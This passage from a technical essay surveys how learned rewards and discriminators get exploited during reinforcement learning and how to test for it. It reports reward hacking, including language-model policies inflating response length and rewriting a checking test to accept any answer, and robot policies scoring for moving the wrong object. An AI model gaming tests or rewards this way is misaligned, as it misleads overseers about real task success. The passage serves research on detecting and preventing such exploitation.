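In the frozen version, the researchers first trained the student to imitate the teacher's responses for one pass through the data. They then held the student fixed and trained the discriminator on the student's output for two passes, before freezing the discriminator and training the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. In the refitted version, the researchers trained the discriminator and student together, and response length remained stable for thousands of steps.

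This supports the PARED result, using a much more flexible discriminator. However, the only evidence of exploitation is the length of the responses, because Chi and colleagues did not report quality scores for the frozen version. The two discriminators had also trained on different material before the student began to maximise their scores. For the main results, Chi and colleagues chose saved versions of the student partly by whether the response length was acceptable, so those results cannot show how often length drifted under refitting.

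The benefit of refitting also depended on training the discriminator first. On one test set, a seven-billion-parameter student scored 49.2 after cloning and 50.8 after training with the refitted reward. Without the discriminator's initial training, the score was 49.0, slightly below cloning. If the discriminator is inaccurate at first, its rewards can push the policy in the wrong direction before refitting improves them.

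### An exploit that appears and then fades

In some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is correct, but the check may have a loophole. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used a refitted discriminator to stop policies from exploiting such a loophole. They did not test a frozen discriminator, but they tracked the exploit during training.

The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The model returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. It is supposed to leave the test unchanged, but it can earn full marks by rewriting the test to accept anything. The reward in their method, VARL, is

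R = 1{ the answer passes the returned test } · D(files)

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the files are a demonstration. An answer that fails the test earns nothing, however much it resembles the expert's.

Tampering became more common around step 30 and then fell, ending at 1%. The researchers suggest that once tampering was frequent, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the policy's work, which removed most of the reward for it. The share of puzzles solved correctly rose from 20% to 60%. Without the discriminator, more than 96% of the answers exploited the test, even when the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the cloned model, at either of two strengths. A tampered answer can reuse most of the words that the cloned model would have written, so a word-by-word penalty may barely affect it.

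The theory of matching would predict a worse outcome, because 10% of the demonstrations also contained tampering. Suppose that 1% of the policy's passing answers tamper with the test. The optimal score is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91 for tampering and 0.9/(0.9 + 0.99) = 0.48 for an honest solution, so the reward should push the policy back towards tampering until it tampers as often as the expert. The real discriminator may not have reached this optimum, or the policy may have produced too few tampered answers to learn from. In either case, refitting does not remove a fault that the demonstrations share, because it can only rule out behaviour that is more common in the policy than in the expert.

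Refitting can also replace steady exploitation with a cycle. In another experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a model to write stories and gave the discriminator the full text. The discriminator relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between longer and shorter as the two networks adjusted to each other. Training was more stable when the discriminator received short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead. The block-and-box example also cycles if the engineers forget the old attempts, because the block then returns to the rim.

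To guard against such forgetting, VARL takes half of the policy outputs in each discriminator batch from recent training and samples the other half at random from all passing outputs so far. The researchers say that this and other measures reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

### Refitting with the wrong labels

A refitted reward can rise while the policy gets no better at the task. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) used worked solutions to mathematical, medical and scientific questions to train language models to reason. They updated the discriminator three times for every policy update and did not test a frozen one, so their results show only what can go wrong despite refitting.

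One variant of the method gives a single reward based on the last token of a solution, and another gives a separate reward at every token. On a set of school mathematics problems, a seven-billion-parameter model solved 70.1% on the first attempt after cloning. Training with the single reward raised this to 85.8%, but a reward at every token gave only 38.4%. On a harder set of questions, the researchers saw learned rewards rise without a lasting gain in accuracy, most often when every token had its own reward. They think frequent rewards amplify the discriminator's mistakes.

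The choice of labels mattered as much as the frequency of the rewards. In a test with a smaller model on the same mathematics problems, the researchers first labeled every expert solution positive and every policy solution negative, as GAIL does, and the model solved 31% of the problems. When they instead labeled a policy solution positive if its final answer matched the expert's, the model solved 56%, and the correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47.

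Both versions refitted the discriminator, so refitting cannot explain the difference. The first version treated the policy's successes as failures, the same false-negative problem that made ordinary GAIL fail in BabyAI. Its discriminator could also separate the two sets by style, because all the policy's writing was in one set. Putting some of that writing in both sets made style less useful for telling them apart. To reduce the reliance on style further, Fanconi and colleagues added negative examples in the expert's style, made by putting deliberate errors into expert solutions.

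These results support repairing the labels, but the repair used information that ORIL's classifier lacks. A program can compare two final answers to a mathematics problem, but for the robot arm, someone would have to establish whether each attempt had put the block in the box. The researchers also used accuracy on separate questions to choose which saved version of each model to test. This makes late exploitation less visible in the final scores, because a version saved before accuracy fell would be chosen.

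### Training a new policy on the finished reward

A reward can work well for the policy it was trained with and fail for a new one. Suppose engineers train a robot arm for a week with a classifier as the reward, refitting it on the arm's attempts. On the first day the arm often knocks the block off the table, and the classifier learns to score this as a failure. By the end of the week the arm never drops the block. If the engineers have kept only the latest attempts, the training data no longer includes a block on the floor, so refitting no longer keeps the score for that outcome low. This doesn't affect the first policy, which has stopped dropping the block, but a new policy moves clumsily at first and drops it within minutes, and the classifier may reward it for that.

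Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested whether updating the reward repairs it in *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They used demonstrations to start the policy and preferences between video clips to keep correcting the reward. They then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new policies. No game showed a significant improvement over the runs where the reward kept being updated, and several went much worse, even though a finished reward model should make the game easier to learn. In Montezuma's Revenge, the new policy repeatedly moved close to the first key without picking it up. People corrected this loophole when they kept giving feedback during training.

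McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* to such tests. They call the policy that trains alongside the reward the *sampler* and a new policy that trains on the frozen reward a *relearner*. They learned their rewards from preferences between pieces of behaviour, not from demonstrations. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, with occasional errors.

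The main experiment's task was to make a simulated half-cheetah run. Each reward-learning run used 2,000 comparisons between 50-step segments, collected in 50 rounds. The researchers varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, from one million to eight million steps in total. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward.

More training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. The researchers attribute this to the quality of the segments being compared. With eight million steps, the sampler soon ran well, so most comparisons were between two good segments. With one million, the segments ranged more evenly from poor to good. A relearner starts out poor, and a reward fitted mainly to good running doesn't reliably guide its improvement.

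This complicates the argument that engineers should correct the reward on what the policy does, because a better policy reaches a narrower range of states, so the corrections cover a narrower range too. VICE-RAQ's queries would tend to narrow in the same way, since they are about the highest-scoring images. In a simple grid world, however, extra training for the sampler did not make relearners noticeably worse.

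A second grid world, of 20 by 20 cells, shows the errors more directly. A wall with a gap two cells wide divides it into an inside and an outside room. The true reward favours staying inside. The samplers stayed there, so few comparisons covered the outside room, and the reward network sometimes gave a high score to one of its cells. With a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers did about equally well in both cases, so an engineer who tested only them would have missed the difference.

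Averaging works because it reduces extreme errors much more than ordinary ones. Suppose that each network's errors in the 200 outside cells are independent and normally distributed, and that a cell attracts the policy if its error is more than three standard deviations above the mean. With one network, the chance that at least one cell does so is about 24%. The average of five independent networks has a standard deviation smaller by a factor of √5, so the same error is 6.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance is practically zero. Real networks share some of their errors, as Xu and Denil found with the two-legged walker, so the benefit is smaller.

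McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward cannot train a new policy, the method has learned a policy and not a reward. That may be enough for someone who only wants the policy. But it means that good behaviour from the first policy is weak evidence that the reward matches the intended objective.

### Finished rewards from demonstrations

The problem is probably worse for discriminators than the retraining failures with preferences suggest. A person comparing two good attempts can still say which is better, so a reward learned from preferences keeps some information about the task. A discriminator's labels record only whether the behaviour came from the expert or the policy, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the signal from PARED's discriminator weakens as the policy approaches the expert. They do not report training a new policy on the final discriminator.

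*BC-IRL* (Szot et al., 2023) found that standard inverse reinforcement learning methods produced rewards that overfitted to the demonstrations, even though the methods refitted the reward while the policy acted in the environment. These methods raise the reward around the demonstrations and lower it where the current policy goes. The resulting rewards gave poor guidance in states that the demonstrations did not cover, which made them unsuitable for training policies in new situations.

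Their alternative, BC-IRL, takes a training step with the current reward, measures how closely the resulting policy reproduces the expert's actions, and adjusts the reward to bring the policy closer. A reward that is high only at the demonstrated positions would do badly on this measure if it did not help the policy reach them. On two simulated robot tasks, the finished rewards gave more than twice the success rate of other methods in difficult new situations. Access to the policy's behaviour was therefore not enough by itself, because the rule for using it to update the reward also mattered.

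A finished discriminator can still be useful for tasks that involve less optimisation against it. Fanconi and colleagues used theirs, without further training, to choose among 16 solutions to each question. This improved accuracy over a random choice in 26 of 27 combinations of model, question set and reward type. The model that had reached only 38.4% with a reward at every token improved the most, to 55.7%, so a reward that had worked poorly for training could still help pick out better answers. Choosing among 16 solutions gives a policy much less chance to find the reward's worst errors than repeated training updates do.

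### Repaired rewards under longer training

It may be easier to correct a flawed reward than to learn a whole one. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started from hand-written rewards with known loopholes. In a traffic simulation, for example, the reward was the average speed of the vehicles, and the policy raised it by using self-driving cars to block an on-ramp so that other vehicles could not join the highway. Their method, PBRR, leaves the hand-written reward in place and learns a correction g:

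r̂(s, a, s′) = r_hand(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where s′ is the next state. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and collects preferences between its trajectories and those of a reference policy, which need not be very good. It then refits g to all the preferences so far.

Many corrections would fit the same preferences, so PBRR adds two penalties. One keeps the correction g close to zero on pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. For pairs that the hand-written reward ranks wrongly, the other keeps g close to zero on the preferred trajectory, so the easiest fix is to lower the reward of the other trajectory. If the reference policy lets traffic merge and the trained policy blocks the ramp, the correction mostly lowers the reward for blocking. Both penalties weaken over the rounds in case the hand-written reward has other kinds of error.

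The researchers tested PBRR on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses for a simulated patient and a grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. A program generated the preferences from the true reward. PBRR did at least as well as every alternative by the end of training and needed fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

The repaired rewards also held up better than those in the half-cheetah experiment, reliably training new policies from different random starting points. When the researchers trained for longer than they had during the repair, performance on the traffic and pandemic tasks stayed the same or improved, but performance on the insulin task eventually got worse. The repair had corrected the errors that policies found within the original training time, and longer training apparently led them to others.

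Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a guarantee that fits this pattern. Under strong assumptions, including error-free preferences, the policy does at least as well as the reference policy once it stops changing between rounds. The proof covers only those two policies, so if longer training produces a different one, the guarantee does not apply to it until someone has compared its behaviour too.

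PBRR starts with much more information than a discriminator does. A person has already written down most of the objective, and each preference is about how good an attempt is, not whether it came from the demonstrations. PBRR's results are encouraging for correcting a reward where policies exploit it, but they do not show that a discriminator refitted on unlabelled attempts would pass the same tests.

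### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Freezing ORIL's classifier and training a policy against it by trial and error would test only the safeguards in the classifier's training. A larger experiment on the same simulated arm could compare all four explanations.

Researchers would train classifiers on the same demonstrations with three different sets of negative examples. The first set would contain only old recordings, with positive-unlabelled learning and TRAIL used to improve training. The second would add attempts by the current policy. The third would instead add the same number of attempts by another policy, to test whether the current policy's behaviour matters or any extra data would help. Researchers would then use each classifier to train two policies, one unconstrained and one penalised for leaving the recorded data.

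The researchers would then freeze every classifier and use it to train new policies from scratch, for twice as long. They would do this once in the original scene and once with a tray beside the box. Throughout, they would compare the learned return with the simulator's record of success. The explanations predict different results:

| Main cause of the problem | Result to expect |
|---|---|
| Poor classifier training | The safeguards prevent exploitation with old recordings alone, and new attempts add little |
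| A policy that leaves the data | The penalty prevents exploitation with all three classifiers |
| Errors that appear only when the policy acts | The current policy's attempts help much more than another policy's |
| Demonstrations that fit several objectives | New policies succeed in the original scene, but some use the tray when it is available |

More than one of these results could occur, because the explanations are compatible. A single run of each combination would not be enough, because a policy can miss an error by chance, as happened in Li's experiment with a faulty answer checker. With five repeats of each combination, the experiment would need 30 policies in the first stage and 60 in the second.

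## Whether tests on stored data can foresee exploitation

Ninety training runs are a slow way to find out which rewards a policy will exploit. If a test on stored recordings could certify a reward before any policy trained on it, engineers could skip most of those runs, and letting the policy act would be convenient but not necessary. The obvious test is to measure the reward's error on held-back recordings. Luo and colleagues, who ran the drawer experiment, cite a 2025 paper by Fluri and colleagues to warn that low prediction error need not lead to low regret (a small shortfall from the best possible return) after optimisation. A short derivation shows how a reward can have low error and still lead to high regret.

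### How a small error becomes a large loss

Let D(s) be the share of recorded frames that show state s, and d_π(s) the share of its time that policy π spends there. The average error of the learned reward r̂ on the recordings is

ε = Σₛ D(s) |r̂(s) − r(s)|

The *coverage coefficient* C_π is the largest value of d_π(s)/D(s) over all states. It is high if the policy spends much of its time in a state that the recordings rarely show. Over H steps, the learned return of π differs from its true return by at most H C_π ε. If π* is the best policy and π̂ the one that maximises the learned return, then

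J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ H ε (C_π* + C_π̂)

The policy π̂ has at least as high a learned return as π*, so its true return can be lower only if the learned reward underestimates the return of π* or overestimates that of π̂. The two coefficients limit how large these errors can be.

Suppose a new classifier for the block-and-box task is much better than the earlier one. It gives 0 to almost every unfinished state and 0.96 to the block in the box, which makes up 5% of the recorded frames. Its only serious mistake is to give 0.97 to the block on the rim, which appears in one frame in 10,000. The average error is 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.0001 × 0.97, or about 0.002. A policy trained to maximise this score still leaves the block on the rim and loses the whole true return of 300. It spends 75% of its time there, so its coverage coefficient is 0.75/0.0001 = 7,500, compared with 15 for the best policy. The bound on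 regret is about 6,300, which is uninformative because the highest possible return is 400. To guarantee a regret below 30, the average error would have to be about one in 100,000. If no recording shows the block on the rim, the coefficient is infinite and there is no bound.

Engineers can't calculate C_π̂ in advance, because it depends on the policy that training will produce. A guarantee for a policy that simply maximises the learned reward therefore has to assume good coverage of every policy that training might choose. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) makes this assumption in its analysis of reward learning.

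### Staying near a reference policy

Pessimism reduces the coverage that the guarantee needs. Suppose J⁻(π) is an estimate that never exceeds the true return of π, and training picks the policy π̂ with the highest J⁻. Then

J(π̂) ≥ J⁻(π̂) ≥ J⁻(π*), so J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − J⁻(π*)

The regret now depends only on how much the estimate underestimates the best policy's return. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) concludes more generally that a pessimistic method can compete with any policy that the recordings cover well, even if they cover the others badly. If engineers in the example subtracted H C_π ε from each policy's learned return, the regret would be at most 2 × 400 × 15 × 0.0021, or about 25.

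To calculate that penalty, they would need the learned reward's error relative to the true reward, but they are trying to do without the true reward. *Pointwise or Pairwise* raises a similar difficulty with its pessimistic method, which needs a bound on the error that remains when no available reward function matches the true one exactly. A worst-case bound can be too crude to help.

A more common restriction is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The exact solution is

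π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) e^{r(τ)/β} / Z

where τ is a whole attempt and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each attempt gets a single score at the end, 0.96 for the box and 0.97 for the rim, and the reference policy reaches the box in 50% of attempts and the rim in 0.01%. Training multiplies the odds of the rim against the box by e^{0.01/β}. With β at 0.1, that is a factor of 1.1, and the rim stays very rare. The two outcomes become equally likely only when β falls to about 0.0012. The penalty therefore protects well against rare failures with a small advantage. It does much less about high-scoring failures that the reference policy already commits often.

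*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites a language model whose responses became, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as likely as under the reference policy. The paper concludes that a dataset collected in advance probably doesn't cover the responses a model produces in realistic training, and is unlikely to yield the best policy.

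### Classification scores and offline policies

These are worst cases, and measurements on real reward models are more encouraging. Konyushkova and colleagues compared the classification scores of their learned rewards with the returns of policies trained offline using those rewards. They first used the simulator's true reward to label the frames of a small validation set as finished or unfinished.

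Accuracy turned out to be a poor guide because finished frames are scarce. If 50 of 1,000 frames are finished, a classifier that calls everything unfinished is 95% accurate. Recall, the share of finished frames that the classifier finds, did not work either. The researchers also rejected the validation loss, because its labels came from the same rough assumptions as the training labels. They settled on three other measures:

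- *precision*, the share of frames classified as finished that really are
- the *F-score*, which combines precision with recall
- the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises both over all possible thresholds

All three measures correlated with policy return, and very high scores reliably went with good policies. But the correlation was not strong, and the researchers found it hard to tell in advance which reward would train the best policy. On the insertion task, for example, versions of ORIL's classifier scored poorly on all three measures but still gave the policy a useful signal.

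The researchers suggest that critic-regularised regression tolerates such errors because its policy copies recorded actions. The experiments with deliberately wrong rewards suggest another reason, which is that the recordings alone can sometimes guide a pessimistic policy towards the task. The result applies to policies trained on recordings. The validation frames came from the same unlabelled data as the frames the reward had to score, whereas a policy that practises on the robot would encounter frames outside that data.

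### Comparing two reward functions directly

If a trusted reward is available, engineers can compare the learned reward with it without training a policy. A plain comparison of the numbers would also count harmless differences such as shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a measure called EPIC that removes these first. It replaces each reward R with

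C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random. Potential-based shaping adds the same amounts to the first term as it subtracts in the average, so it cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change it.

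Gleave and colleagues also proved a bound on regret. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for rewards R_A and R_B, then

G_A(π_A) − G_A(π_B) ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖₂ D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

where G_A is the return under R_A and ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of that reward. K plays the same part as the coverage coefficient: at every time step, neither policy may make any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the chosen set. A uniform set always satisfies this, but with 100 states and 4 actions K can be as high as 40,000. With γ at 0.99, the factor in front of the reward's size and the distance is then 64 million.

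The researchers tested the measure in a simulation where a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They calculated each distance on transitions from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. They then trained policies from scratch on each reward.

| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
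| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

AIRL learns a reward from demonstrations by training a discriminator against a policy, so its reward is the closest to those discussed here. The policy trained alongside the reward scored −5.4, but new policies trained on that reward did far worse, as in the retraining tests. EPIC detected this fault without retraining.

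The researchers designed the Mirage reward to defeat such tests. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. On expert data it looked nearly perfect, and on random data it looked better than the reward fitted to labels, yet the policies trained on it were the worst in the table. The mixed data revealed the flaw because the expert led the point around the wall and random actions then moved the point off the direct route. The block on the rim is a similar case, and engineers would find it only if they thought to include it in the comparison.

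EPIC has two further weaknesses. Its random draws combine states that could never follow one another, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward gives inaccurate values for such transitions because its training data contained none. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC is *sound*, which roughly means that a small distance guarantees a small loss relative to the difference between the best and worst achievable returns. Suppose a ball rolls left or right at random after every push, and two rewards both give 10 or −10 depending on the side. One adds 1 for a gentle push and subtracts 1 for a hard one, and the other does the reverse. The random part is the same in both rewards and raises their correlation to 0.98, so the distance is only 0.1, although gentle pushes are best under one reward and hard pushes under the other.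 The bound above still holds, because it grows with the size of the reward, including the random part.

### Ranking policies without a true reward

Outside benchmarks, there is seldom a true reward to compare the learned one with. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) instead use pairs of recorded trajectories, one preferred and one rejected. Their *policy preference alignment coefficient* measures whether a reward ranks a series of policies in the right order.

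They first estimate from the preferred trajectories how valuable each action would be if an expert took over afterwards. Then they clone the policy behind the rejected trajectories and improve it in steps:

π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) exp( Â_k(s, a)/α )

where Â_k is the estimated advantage of action a over what π_k would usually do, and α sets the size of the step. If the estimates are exact, every policy in the series is provably better than the one before. The researchers run each policy from the recorded starting states, add up the candidate reward, and calculate the rank correlation between the resulting order and the known one. With five policies, a reward that swaps only the best two gets 0.9.

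The method needs neither the true reward nor reinforcement learning on the candidate reward, but it must train a series of policies, using a weighted form of cloning, and run them. The same series can be used to test every candidate, so the method takes little work per reward when there are many to test.

In a grid world with a locked door, the coefficient was 0.98 for both the true reward and a shaped version of it. Adding a small bonus for visiting an irrelevant cell lowered it to 0.64, and a large bonus lowered it to 0.48. A constant reward scored −0.94. A simpler test, which checks only whether the preferred trajectories outscore the rejected ones, gave 1.0 to all of these rewards except the constant one. Results on the half-cheetah were similar.

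The researchers built all the test rewards by hand, so it is not yet clear how well the coefficient works for learned ones. Wang and colleagues also state that a high coefficient shows only that a reward is adequate for behavior the supplied trajectories cover. Those trajectories come from a series of policies ranging from mediocre to expert. If none of these policies leaves the block on the rim, the score the reward gives that outcome cannot affect the ranking.

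### A reward model that paid for the wrong object

General-purpose reward models for robots provide a practical test of such measures. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) compared its model with an earlier one, RoboReward, which scores progress from 1 to 5. A common measure tracks how steadily the score rises during videos of successful attempts. On newly collected recordings that neither model had trained on, the average correlation between score and time was 0.94 for Robometer and 0.88 for the smaller version of RoboReward, so both looked good by this measure.

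A real arm then practised moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table, with the reward model also used to detect when the task was done. Success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

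Videos of successes can't reveal false positives. A test that included failures gave more warning. It measured how well each model's scores matched the true order of failed, partial and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Robometer scored 0.64 and RoboReward 0.50. Liang and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained a version of Robometer on progress labels alone. Its correlation with time was 0.93, almost as high as the full model's, but its ranking score was only 0.31. In two simulated tasks, the versions with better ranking scores also trained policies faster. So stored data can be informative about a reward if it contains the right failures.

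### Success and exploitation rising together

Robometer did better than RoboReward in these tests, but *CriticHack* found the same kind of error in it, because success and wrong-drawer failures rose together in the drawer experiment. Luo and colleagues later repeated the comparison with new random seeds. Over all eight runs with each reward, wrong-drawer failures were 8.3 points higher for policies trained with Robometer than for those trained on the simulator's own record, with a margin of error of 3.3. Both measures also rose with the larger version of RoboReward, success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

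The researchers also ran the policies on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row:

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

An engineer who watched only the success rate would have been satisfied with the Robometer policies. The usual check on the reward would not have helped. On the initial policy's 512 attempts, a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. This figure, the AUC, is an average over two kinds of failure. In 352 of the 424 failures the robot opened no wrong drawer, and successes outscored those 91% of the time. In the other 72 it opened the wrong drawer, and successes outscored those only 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Weighted by their numbers, the two give

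(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if every wrong-drawer attempt had outscored every success, the total would still have been 0.76.

### A check on the initial policy

The formula for training with a penalty explains why wrong-drawer failures and successes both became more common. When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average over all attempts. Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average reward of 0.61 and successes 0.64, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Both therefore replaced low-scoring failures during training, and wrong-drawer failures did not need to score higher than successes to increase.

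The researchers turned this into a test. They run the initial policy, label each attempt by its outcome, and score it with the candidate reward. They flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher than the alternatives. On the drawer task, the alternatives are all the other attempts. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks mostly replaced correct ones, and the test compares wrong stacks with correct stacks.

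Before training, the researchers predicted that Robometer would make wrong stacks more common in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. The test's predictions were correct in all nine studies where the researchers tried it, and they had made seven of the predictions before training. Each test took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

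The rule is exact only for weak optimisation. Under stronger optimisation, the outcomes with the very highest scores displace the others, even successes. In one run where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. The test also covers only failures that someone has named and that the initial policy already commits. It would flag leaving the block on the rim if the robot sometimes did that, but fine-tuning can create behaviour that the initial policy never showed.

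Training more gently only slowed the growth of the failures. Luo and colleagues propose changing the reward. After each simulated attempt, software returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the images again, and scores them with the same Robometer. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer now appears to have achieved nothing, and the average score of such failures drops from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training policies on this reward raised their success rate by 14.1 points and their rate of wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points. On the stacking task, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. The failures still grew when the researchers rendered the images again without moving anything back, so the reset was responsible for the improvement.

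The remedy needs no labels, but it needs a simulator during training. It removes only rewards earned by moving the wrong object. Putting the block on the rim would still earn the same score, because the block is the object the instruction names.

### What each test requires

| Test | When engineers can run it | Information needed beyond the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss of a discriminator | Before training | None |
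| Precision and F-score | Before training | Labels for individual frames |
| EPIC | Before training | A true or trusted reward |
| Policy preference coefficient | Before training, by running cloned policies | Preferred and rejected trajectories |
| *CriticHack*'s test | Before training, by running the initial policy | An outcome label for each attempt |
| AUC of demonstrations against the policy's output | Once a policy has trained on the reward | None |
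| Retraining a new policy | After the reward is finished | A measure of true success |

Held-out loss and AUC can both be computed without outside information. Held-out loss reveals memorisation but cannot detect a misleading feature that all the recordings share. An AUC well below 0.5, as with the frozen reward that favoured long responses, shows that the policy now outscores the expert, but only after the policy has changed. Distinguishing exploitation from real improvement over the expert also requires some measure of quality.

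How useful the early tests are depends on how the policy will train. ORIL's policy learns from recordings, so labelled frames from those recordings test the same scores that its critic will use. For a policy that practises on a robot, a good result becomes less informative as the policy moves away from the behaviour tested. Engineers could repeat *CriticHack*'s test during training. Four rounds of 120 attempts would require 480 labels, about a tenth as many as labelling every attempt in one of *CriticHack*'s training runs. Those rounds would include failures that the initial policy never made.
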